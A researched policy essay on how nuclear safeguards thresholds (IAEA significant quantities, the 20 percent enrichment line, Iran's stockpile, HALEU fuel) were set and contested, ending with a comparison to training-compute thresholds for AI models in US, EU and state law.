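In 1994 the IAEA was spending about $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd thought the cost could easily double if the agency had to account for smaller losses. Moore gives a similar estimate for cutting the significant quantity to 4 kilograms.

Doubling is a fair rule of thumb, but the effect would vary a lot from site to site. In the store with 100 cans, halving the significant quantity raises the number that inspectors must open from 44 to 69, a little over half. If the same plutonium were in 2,000 containers of 100 grams each, the number would nearly double, from about 57 to 112. At research reactors, inspectors already check for a single missing fuel assembly, so even Cochran and Paine's value of about 3 kilograms would make little difference to the counting. The burden would be greatest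 at plants that separate plutonium or make fuel from it.

Marilyn Meigs, an executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which separated plutonium from used fuel, suspected the Natural Resources Defense Council of wanting to shut down the reprocessing industry. She said that plants would have to refit their equipment to measure smaller quantities at any time and place, at ruinous expense, and that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. Her suspicion had some basis, since Cochran openly said that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce. But that motive does not affect whether 8 kilograms is too high, and the absence of diversions is weak evidence that the figure is low enough.

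Member states could have afforded more inspectors if they had wanted them, because the sums were small by the nuclear industry's standards. In the mid-1990s, Japan expected its new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to cost $18 billion to $20 billion. Doubling the IAEA's worldwide inspection budget would have cost another $68 million a year, less than half a percent of the price of that plant. Operators would also have had costs, which could well have been larger than those to governments.

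### Too lenient and too strict

Moore recommends a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the significant quantities of different materials with one another and with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the IAEA may be regulating some materials too lightly while demanding disproportionately tight accounting for others. If so, cutting every significant quantity eightfold would be a poor remedy, because it would leave the imbalances in place.

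Such an imbalance can arise with highly enriched uranium because the significant quantity is the same at 20 percent enrichment as at 93, although a weapon-maker would need considerably more uranium-235 at 20 percent. A single value must therefore be too strict at the bottom of the range or too lenient at the top. Critics who want a lower value are usually thinking of material at the top of the range.

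This approach also makes cost less of an obstacle, because inspectors could spend less time on material of little use in a weapon and more on the rest. Goddard and colleagues suggest changes that might make safeguards more effective and cheaper, but they accept that these would have drawbacks. A more detailed table would need more rows or a formula, and states would argue over each one. Governments might readily accept looser values that benefited them and resist tighter ones.

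### Judging a whole country

Undeclared sites were a more urgent problem for the IAEA than the size of the significant quantity. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme at sites it had never declared. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had also produced their weapons material outside safeguards, though none of them was then a member of the treaty. Lowering the significant quantity would not have exposed any of these programmes, because inspectors can only account for material at plants they know about.

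In 1993 the IAEA began a review of its whole system, known as Programme 93+2 because it was due to finish in two years. The review covered the significant quantities, and the agency told Cochran and Paine that it was studying the effects of changing them alongside new measures against undeclared activity. It went ahead with the new measures but did not change the quantities.

One of the measures was environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant and analyse the dust. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who thought it had dramatically improved confidence in the IAEA's ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants. The test does not depend on the significant quantity, because a few particles can reveal what a plant has been making even if all its declared material is accounted for.

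Another was the additional protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and wider access. Together these measures allowed the IAEA to move towards state-level safeguards, in which it plans inspections for a country as a whole. Its analysts consider how that country could obtain weapons material, given its plants, expertise and whatever else they know, and inspectors concentrate on the most plausible routes.

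Two countries might each have 8 kilograms of plutonium, or one significant quantity, in used reactor fuel, while only one has a plant that can extract it. Under the older approach, inspectors would check both stores against the same goals. Under a state-level approach, they would watch the fuel more closely in the country with the plant. In the other country, they might check the fuel less often and spend the time looking for signs of a hidden extraction plant, without which the fuel is of no use for a weapon.

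According to teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), routine inspections at an ordinary power reactor fall from four a year to one under the additional protocol. But the total saving is only about 5 percent, and it comes after some years of extra work, about five in Japan and Canada. The slides still describe the significant quantities as "overly generous".

The IAEA also changed how it reports its results. It used to score each facility on whether inspectors had met their goals. According to FDD (2017), an American think tank, inspectors fully met the quantity goal in 2000 at 88 percent of the 276 facilities with direct-use material, and partly met it at another 7 percent. In its report for that year, the IAEA analysed the reasons for each failure, but it gave less detail in its reports for 2010 and 2015. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states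 in 2024* gives the recent results by country, with the IAEA reaching conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards.

A judgement about a whole country can take the country's skill into account, which a single worldwide number cannot, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether inspectors met a goal of 8 kilograms at 88 percent of facilities, whereas a conclusion about a country rests on analysis that the IAEA mostly keeps confidential. A government that receives more inspections than its neighbour may also complain of unfair treatment. In 1983 the IAEA listed the requirement not to discriminate between states among its practical problems. The significant quantity avoids that complaint because it is the same for every country, and inspectors still use it in their planning.

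### Why the values have not moved

The supposedly provisional values are now almost fifty years old. Some weapons experts suggested in 1994 that governments had kept them high to make bomb-building look difficult and to allow a nuclear industry to grow. That may explain why some governments have been reluctant to change the values, but it doesn't explain where they came from, since the main figures match those in the UN's 1967 cost estimate.

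The governments that would have to approve lower values would also have to pay for them and admit more inspectors to their own plants. From 1985 they allowed the IAEA's budget almost no real growth, while its duties expanded. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that from 1984 to 2019 the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from about 20 tonnes to 420, while the verification budget grew from about $70 million to $160 million, not adjusted for inflation. With over twenty times as much material to monitor, the IAEA would have struggled to maintain its existing standard, let alone meet a stricter one.

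Lower significant quantities would also have made the IAEA's record look worse. Measurement error at the largest plants already exceeds one significant quantity, and with a value of 1 kilogram the same would have been true at many smaller plants. The IAEA would have had to report that it was missing its goals at those plants, even though only the significant quantity had changed.

Secrecy has made it harder to persuade people of any particular value on technical grounds. The governments that know best how little material a weapon needs have long classified the minimum amounts, so they cannot publish the evidence for a new figure. Cochran and Paine had to rely on their own calculations, public documents and conversations with weapons experts who would not be named. The IAEA's other members would have had to accept a costly change on the word of a few nuclear-armed states or an environmental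 group.

There is also no obvious lower value to choose. Garwin's 4 kilograms and Cochran and Paine's 1 kilogram rest on different views of how skilled the maker might be and how weak an explosion should count, and those differences can't be resolved by measurement. William Quirk, a weapons specialist at Lawrence Livermore, thought it probably made sense to lower the value if the cost was bearable, whether the right number was 4, 2 or 1. Member states could agree that 8 kilograms was too high without agreeing on a replacement. Moore argues that they should at least recognise the resulting gap in safeguards, keep reassessing it, and change the values if the risk becomes too great.

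## The enrichment line tested by Iran's programme and new reactor fuels, 2003 to 2026

The 20 percent line for highly enriched uranium has proved as durable as the significant quantities, but Iran's programme and new reactor fuels have tested it since 2003. Iran enriched uranium up to the line and then far past it, while IAEA inspectors measured the results. Reactor companies now want tonnes of fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just below the line, and some weapons specialists think that this quantity could be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

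### Counting atoms

Enriching uranium to 20 percent removes most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach weapon grade (about 90 percent), even though 20 is less than a quarter of 90. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. An enrichment plant keeps the 7 and removes uranium-238 atoms. At 20 percent, the 7 make up a fifth of the 35 atoms that remain, and the other 28 are uranium-238. The plant has already removed 965 of the 993, and it needs to remove only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

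| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the original 993 removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 993 | None |
| 3.67 percent | 184 | 81 percent |
| 5 percent | 133 | 87 percent |
| 20 percent | 28 | 97 percent |
| 60 percent | 4.7 | 99.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.8 | 99.9 percent |

The count is idealised, because a real plant loses some uranium-235 with its waste. It also overstates how much of the work is done, since the last atoms take more work to remove than the first. Most plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier isotope outwards. Each one raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 only slightly, so the uranium has to pass through many in turn. Going from natural uranium to 20 percent multiplies the ratio about 35 times, and going from 20 to 90 percent multiplies it about 36 times. This means 20 percent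 is only about halfway in number of steps, but the second half needs far fewer machines because so little material is left by then.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from a Washington policy group, estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapon-grade uranium, and gives this as the simple reason the line matters. But the officials who chose the line in 1954 were thinking about the performance of research reactors. The estimate also doesn't single out 20 percent, because the share of unwanted atoms removed rises without a jump anywhere in the table. A plant that makes ordinary power-reactor fuel at 5 percent has already removed 87 percent of them.

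The fact sheet's second argument applies to research reactors in particular. Fuel with more uranium-238 produces more plutonium in the reactor. Below 20 percent enrichment, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the plutonium in the used fuel becomes a bigger worry than the uranium in the fresh fuel. Cutting enrichment much further would therefore gain less than it seems to. This is a better reason for stopping near 20 percent, though it doesn't yield an exact figure.

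### Iran reaches 20 percent

The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, while Iran has always said that its work is peaceful. In December 2003 Iran signed an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and applied it provisionally until February 2006. Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on the programme and ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment. That order set a limit of zero, the easiest kind to understand, but Iran ignored it and kept enriching uranium to up to 5 percent.

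In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent. It said it needed fuel for the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s and which now runs on 20 percent fuel. The explanation was hard to dismiss because the American policy of converting research reactors had made uranium enriched to just below 20 percent their normal fuel. Iran could therefore do about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium while making a recognised civilian product.

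Hafstad had suggested 20 percent for countries that would buy fuel from the United States and could not enrich it themselves. A small stock at 20 percent was of little use to such a country for weapons. If a country has centrifuges, however, it can enrich the same stock further, and most of the work of enriching it for weapons is already done. A rule based only on enrichment level does not account for this difference.

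### The limits of 2015

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with six governments and the European Union that set much lower limits. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, weighed as uranium hexafluoride, the compound centrifuges process as a gas. The negotiators also capped the number of centrifuges. They wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it broke the agreement.

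Much of the constraint on Iran came from the limit on its stock of enriched uranium. Three hundred kilograms of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and at 3.67 percent enrichment only 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235. This is less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Even if Iran had enriched the whole stock without losing any, it would have had to produce most of the 25 kilograms from natural uranium, in which only seven of every thousand atoms are uranium-235.

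Neither limit would have been enough alone. Ten tonnes of uranium at 3.67 percent contains 367 kilograms of uranium-235, so a country could gain a large head start by accumulating low-enriched uranium without breaching an enrichment limit. If the agreement had limited only the quantity, Iran could have held 203 kilograms at 60 percent, which contains almost five significant quantities. Hafstad's 1954 rule had also combined an enrichment limit with a cap on quantity, and the 2015 agreement restored that combination for Iran.

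Engineers can estimate how long a given stock and number of centrifuges would take to produce a certain amount of weapon-grade uranium. The negotiators had to make a political judgement about how long other governments would need to notice a breach, agree on a response and carry it out, and they settled on a year. Cochran had complained that IAEA inspectors could report a diversion on time and diplomats could still have no time to act. A smaller stock at a lower enrichment solved that problem by increasing the time needed to make a bomb, which more frequent inspections could not have done.

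To get below the limit, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia at the end of 2015.

### Sixty percent

The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran exceeded both the stock and the enrichment limits in July 2019 and resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February 2021 it stopped applying the additional protocol and barred inspectors from the workshops where it made centrifuges, and the agency has had no reliable count of the machines since then. Iran began enriching to 60 percent that April.

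The IAEA puts uranium enriched to 20 percent and to 60 percent in the same category, although by the atom count, going from 20 to 60 percent removes 23 of the last 28 atoms of uranium-238. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, notes that Iran is the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent.

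The same report gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's stock, for 13 June 2025. These are the figures for uranium hexafluoride, with the weight of the uranium alone. The last two columns are upper bounds that assume all the uranium in each row was at the top of its range:

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
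| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

Iran had another 834.4 kilograms of enriched uranium in other forms. The total, just under 9.9 tonnes, was about 49 times what the 2015 agreement had allowed. The 60 percent material made up less than a twentieth of the uranium hexafluoride by weight but contained about two-fifths of its uranium-235.

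The third row has two figures because the significant quantity changes abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. The lower figure applies if the uranium was just below 20 percent, and the higher one if it was exactly 20 percent.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned in 2025 that the 60 percent stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it decided to, but added that this did not mean Iran had one. That figure matches the 10.6 significant quantities in the table. Cochran and Paine had objected to this kind of conversion from significant quantities to bombs.

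The enrichment limits made Iran's breaches clear. Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, inspectors confirmed that it had, and nobody had to argue about what the number meant. But the limits did not determine how governments should respond to a breach, and governments had not agreed on that in advance.

### Seventeen months without a count

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

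The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report from the day before war broke out again, records that at the end of July 2025 the agency reminded Iran of its goal of detecting any diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month. The check needed to meet that goal was already overdue. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on procedures for renewed inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Inspectors returned at least once to nearly all the undamaged sites but have not entered any of the bombed ones.

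In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20 and 60 percent. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the war that followed was still going on in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that neither country has launched major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025. But the IAEA's June report describes damage in March 2026 to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

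The IAEA sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026. The report is confidential, but journalists have seen it. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have visited only one site since the war began, the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably there too.

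Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the morning the bombing started. The estimate is well supported, since inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. News reports still often give this figure as Iran's current stock, but nobody outside Iran can say how much of the uranium survived the strikes, where it is now, or whether Iran has enriched it further.

Each side blames the other for the deadlock. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented inspections, and accused Iran of stonewalling. The day before, Iran had sent member states a statement blaming the American and Israeli attacks. Iran also argued that the United States, as a member of the board, would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. That risk is a real problem for safeguards, because they depend on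 a state's willingness to reveal where its material is. But Iran's safeguards agreement makes no exception for threats, and the agency says Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

A settlement would need new limits. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance said in October that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity, but did not make clear what that meant. Iran has ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, which it did in 2015, according to International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026). The word "meaningful" leaves room for bargaining, but inspectors would have nothing to check until somebody replaced it with a number. They would also need an up-to-date count of the existing stock, because the route to a bomb is much shorter if Iran still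 has the 60 percent material.

### Tonnes of fuel just below the line

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, but many new designs need HALEU at 10 percent or more. In a very small core, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the reactor could not start on ordinary fuel. Officials introduced the 20 percent limit as a ceiling, but Kemp and colleagues report that most designers favour 19.75 percent, just below it, because extra uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design and HEU is politically unwelcome.

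Planned reactor cores contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU, far more than research reactors use. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobbying organisation, urged the US government to make more than 100 tons a year available by the late 2020s. At 19.75 percent enrichment, 100 tons would contain nearly 20 tons of uranium-235. By comparison, the United States exported a total of 22.6 tonnes of HEU between 1957 and 2012. Congress has since provided billions of dollars for demonstration reactors and fuel production, and American agencies are funding more than ten reactor concepts that would use HALEU.

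Kemp and colleagues argued in 2024 that the government had never properly assessed what this much HALEU would mean for security. They estimated from published data that HALEU above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon, and that a single power reactor might hold enough for one. They accepted that such a weapon would be large and hard to design, but saw no convincing reason to think it couldn't be built. They thought a country with a stock of the fuel could be days away from a bomb.

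They recommended that the American weapons laboratories conduct a new review and that an independent body check it, since the Department of Energy both promotes HALEU and runs the laboratories. They also proposed restricting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent enrichment. Under their proposal, if companies kept using higher enrichments, large enough quantities would move from Category II security, which aims to detect a theft early, to Category I security, which aims to prevent one.

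### The replies

The American Nuclear Society (2024) objected in an open letter that September. It wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone had tried to divert it. It also argued that turning the fuel into a weapon would be highly complex, and impossible for some types of fuel. The society opposed a change by the United States alone because it thought countries should settle such definitions together through the IAEA.

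The record of research reactors is weak evidence about power reactors. Early research reactors with fuel enriched to 20 percent stayed within or close to Hafstad's cap, while Kemp and colleagues worry about cores ten to several hundred times larger. In its letter, the society also says that the IAEA set today's definitions after carefully considering the risks at every enrichment. Less of that consideration is public than the society implies. In 1977 the US government preferred to divide the two classes of uranium at 10 percent, and it accepted 20 percent without a new technical study.

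The society's point about acting alone is stronger. If American companies could sell only fuel enriched below 12 percent, buyers could turn to Russia or another supplier, and the United States would have less influence over how they protected their fuel. An American limit might still encourage others to follow, as the return to 20 percent for research reactors did after 1978, but that change came with a programme to develop suitable fuel.

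Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, argue that Kemp and colleagues used a simple estimation method outside the range for which physicists devised it. The same method would also predict a large explosion from uranium enriched to only 6 percent, although Kemp and colleagues themselves think that a weapon at that enrichment would need a prohibitive amount of material. The method alone therefore cannot show the lowest enrichment at which a weapon is practical.

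They also quote more of the 1984 testimony by Carson Mark, the former Los Alamos weapons designer, whom Kemp and colleagues cite in support of a 10 percent limit. Mark told Congress that it was possible "on paper to imagine" an explosion at that enrichment, but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous". He described HEU as a range of different materials and warned against treating it as a black-and-white category.

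This criticism makes the figure of 12 percent much less certain, but it doesn't establish 20 percent or any other figure. Cosgrove and Read concede that nobody can measure the difficulty properly without classified information. According to an abstract by Edwin Lyman, one of Kemp's co-authors, public reports from American national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. Both sides could accept that description, but it would favour the critics of HALEU under the IAEA's definition of a significant quantity, which depends on whether the possibility of an explosive "cannot be excluded".

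Cosgrove and Read's other main objection concerns cost. Kemp and colleagues had written that a limit of 10 to 12 percent would let many designs go ahead with only modest economic consequences. Cosgrove and Read point out that the source for this was a workshop on microreactors, which typically produce 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity, and that the workshop's findings don't apply to other types of reactor.

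Such a limit would make some of the smallest reactors impossible, along with the smaller versions of reactors that use TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium spheres in coatings that can withstand very high temperatures. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, would be affected most. Fast neutrons are much less likely to cause fission in uranium-235, so these reactors need a higher concentration of fissile material, above 12 percent if they run on uranium. Their designers could switch to plutonium, the fuel they traditionally expected to use. Cosgrove and Read doubt that this would make the world safer, and it is hard to see how it could, since plutonium can be used in a weapon without enrichment and a weapon needs much less plutonium than uranium.

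The critics objected that Kemp and colleagues had announced the result of a review in advance, by writing that a key outcome should be a lower limit. Despite their differences, the critics did not oppose holding a review.

### What a lower limit would protect against

The argument has mostly been about direct use, in which a thief or a government puts HALEU into a weapon without enriching it further. A limit of 10 to 12 percent would protect well against that if the estimate by Kemp and colleagues is right, but it would do far less to hinder a government with centrifuges. For every 7 atoms of uranium-235, 51 atoms of uranium-238 remain at 12 percent enrichment and 28 remain at 20 percent. More than nine-tenths of the original 993 are gone at either level, so the government would already have a large head start.

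A stock of HALEU is a concern for this second reason even if Cosgrove and Read are right about the first. A tonne at 19.75 percent contains 197.5 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly eight times the significant quantity for HEU. Iran's history shows that the risk depends heavily on whether the owner can enrich it further. Few countries can, so exporters could address much of this risk by assessing each buyer, without changing the limit for everyone. Thieves are even less likely to have an enrichment plant, so the risk from theft depends mainly on the disputed question of whether HALEU can be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

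### A quantity limit for HALEU

Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, has since proposed guarding the fuel more heavily without banning it. Lyman calculates that an amount containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235 would be about as attractive to a thief as a Category I quantity of HEU or plutonium, and thinks it should have similar protection.

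The threshold of 20 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to about 100 kilograms of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment, or 200 kilograms at 10 percent. It is four times the HEU threshold because HALEU is harder to use in a weapon. A typical research reactor would stay below it, but most of the planned power reactors would exceed it, since Lyman estimates that they need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes.

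This proposal avoids the strongest objection to the 12 percent limit, because a fast reactor could keep using HALEU as long as its owner paid for the guards. It also revives the idea behind Hafstad's cap with a more lenient figure, since Hafstad's limit of about 6 kilograms of uranium-235 was for a whole country.

The cost of guards could still matter, especially for a microreactor meant to run with few staff. Lyman's threshold also depends on an estimate of what thieves could do with HALEU, which the weapons laboratories could check better than outsiders. But a security category that proved too strict would be easier to correct than a fuel limit, because operators could dismiss some guards but could not easily redesign a finished reactor to use a different fuel.

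### The study and the rollout

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, responded in January 2025. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) wrote that the agency regularly assessed the risks of HALEU in largely classified reports and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The academies had already looked at HALEU in a 2023 report on reactors and fuels, which Kemp and colleagues cite in support of a review and the American Nuclear Society cites against a unilateral limit.

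Hruby named reactor type and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as the important factors, so the agency was already considering more than a single percentage. Hruby was about to be replaced as administrator with the change of president. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which one of Kemp's co-authors helped to found, said in its note *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* that it remained to be seen whether the next administrator would be as open to the question. At that point, though, the study still looked likely to go ahead.

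The new administration has made HALEU a priority. In March 2026 the United States received 1.7 tonnes of it from a closed research facility in Japan, according to *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of the NNSA's non-proliferation office. The uranium came as more than 18,000 small coated plates in 75 casks, on a purpose-built ship guarded by a British police force. If it was enriched to at least 10 percent, it contained at least 170 kilograms of uranium-235, more than eight times Lyman's threshold. The Department of Energy plans to make the uranium available to companies developing reactors.

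The newsletter presents HALEU as a contribution to non-proliferation because it can replace weapon-grade uranium and plutonium. That is true of research reactors that used to run on HEU, but a power company that chooses HALEU over fuel at 5 percent is using more highly enriched uranium. The NNSA helps American companies plan for security and inspections while they design their reactors, and has worked with ten so far. One of them will need fewer full-time guards as a result and expects to save millions of dollars over the life of its plant, which suggests why companies would resist a move to Category I.

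Supply is growing in small steps. In July 2026 the Department of Energy conditionally promised HALEU to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to Radiant for a microreactor that will serve the US Air Force (World Nuclear News, *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, 2026). The NRC also approved the manufacture of TRISO fuel at a plant in Richland, Washington (World Nuclear News, *TRISO approval, HALEU pact advance US nuclear fuel*, 2026). The enrichment company Centrus is expanding its capacity, partly with advance payments from customers. One customer, the reactor developer Antares, expects its first deliveries by the end of the decade (World Nuclear News, *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract*, 2026).

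Governments still have a few years to change the security rules before large amounts of HALEU are in regular use. They have less time to lower the enrichment limit, because each reactor designed around 19.75 percent makes a lower limit more expensive to adopt. Kemp and colleagues called for a quick review so that companies would know the risks before they settled on a design.

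## Training-compute thresholds and the comparison with fissile material, 2023 to 2026

Like the proposed limits on HALEU, the first American threshold for AI models applied mostly to products that did not exist yet. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). The European Union and two American states have since written similar thresholds into law, and several groups of researchers want a treaty that would cap training compute at such a threshold.

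### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
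| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; larger companies must also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same as in California, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order left companies free to train and release models, but they had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also required anyone with a computing cluster that had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report its location. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days.

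In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. In the same notice, the developer may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

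These duties have applied since August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission intends to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keep its formal powers in reserve (European Commission, 2026). It may lack the staff to do much more. In a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the group Pour Demain judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

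California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

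New York copied most of this. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

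Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) explains both methods in its guidelines on the AI Act. For most large language models, the first method comes to:

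training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula is for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

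Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold but about a third of the US thresholds. To reach 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that it achieves half of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the model above. Because the two methods use different records, an outsider who knows how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can check the company's compute figure without knowing the model's design.

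The Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. Inspectors could not safeguard a plutonium plant with errors that large, since even a 1 percent error can hide several significant quantities. The tolerance matters much less for AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of these rules, reports that the compute of the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, 30 percent is little more than two months' growth.

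Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission includes those used to produce synthetic training data, unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. A developer can therefore put most of the computation into the parent and keep the smaller model under the threshold.

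Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. Later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, and many companies may fine-tune the same model, which would make a running total hard to keep. The EU and both states count the later stages too. This seems safer, because it prevents an undercount when those stages are large and otherwise changes the total very little. The Commission also avoids most of the difficulty of keeping a total by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

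### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

None of these laws bases its main threshold on a measured danger. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do and describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold", but does not explain the choice of that number. The American order gives no reason for 10^26.

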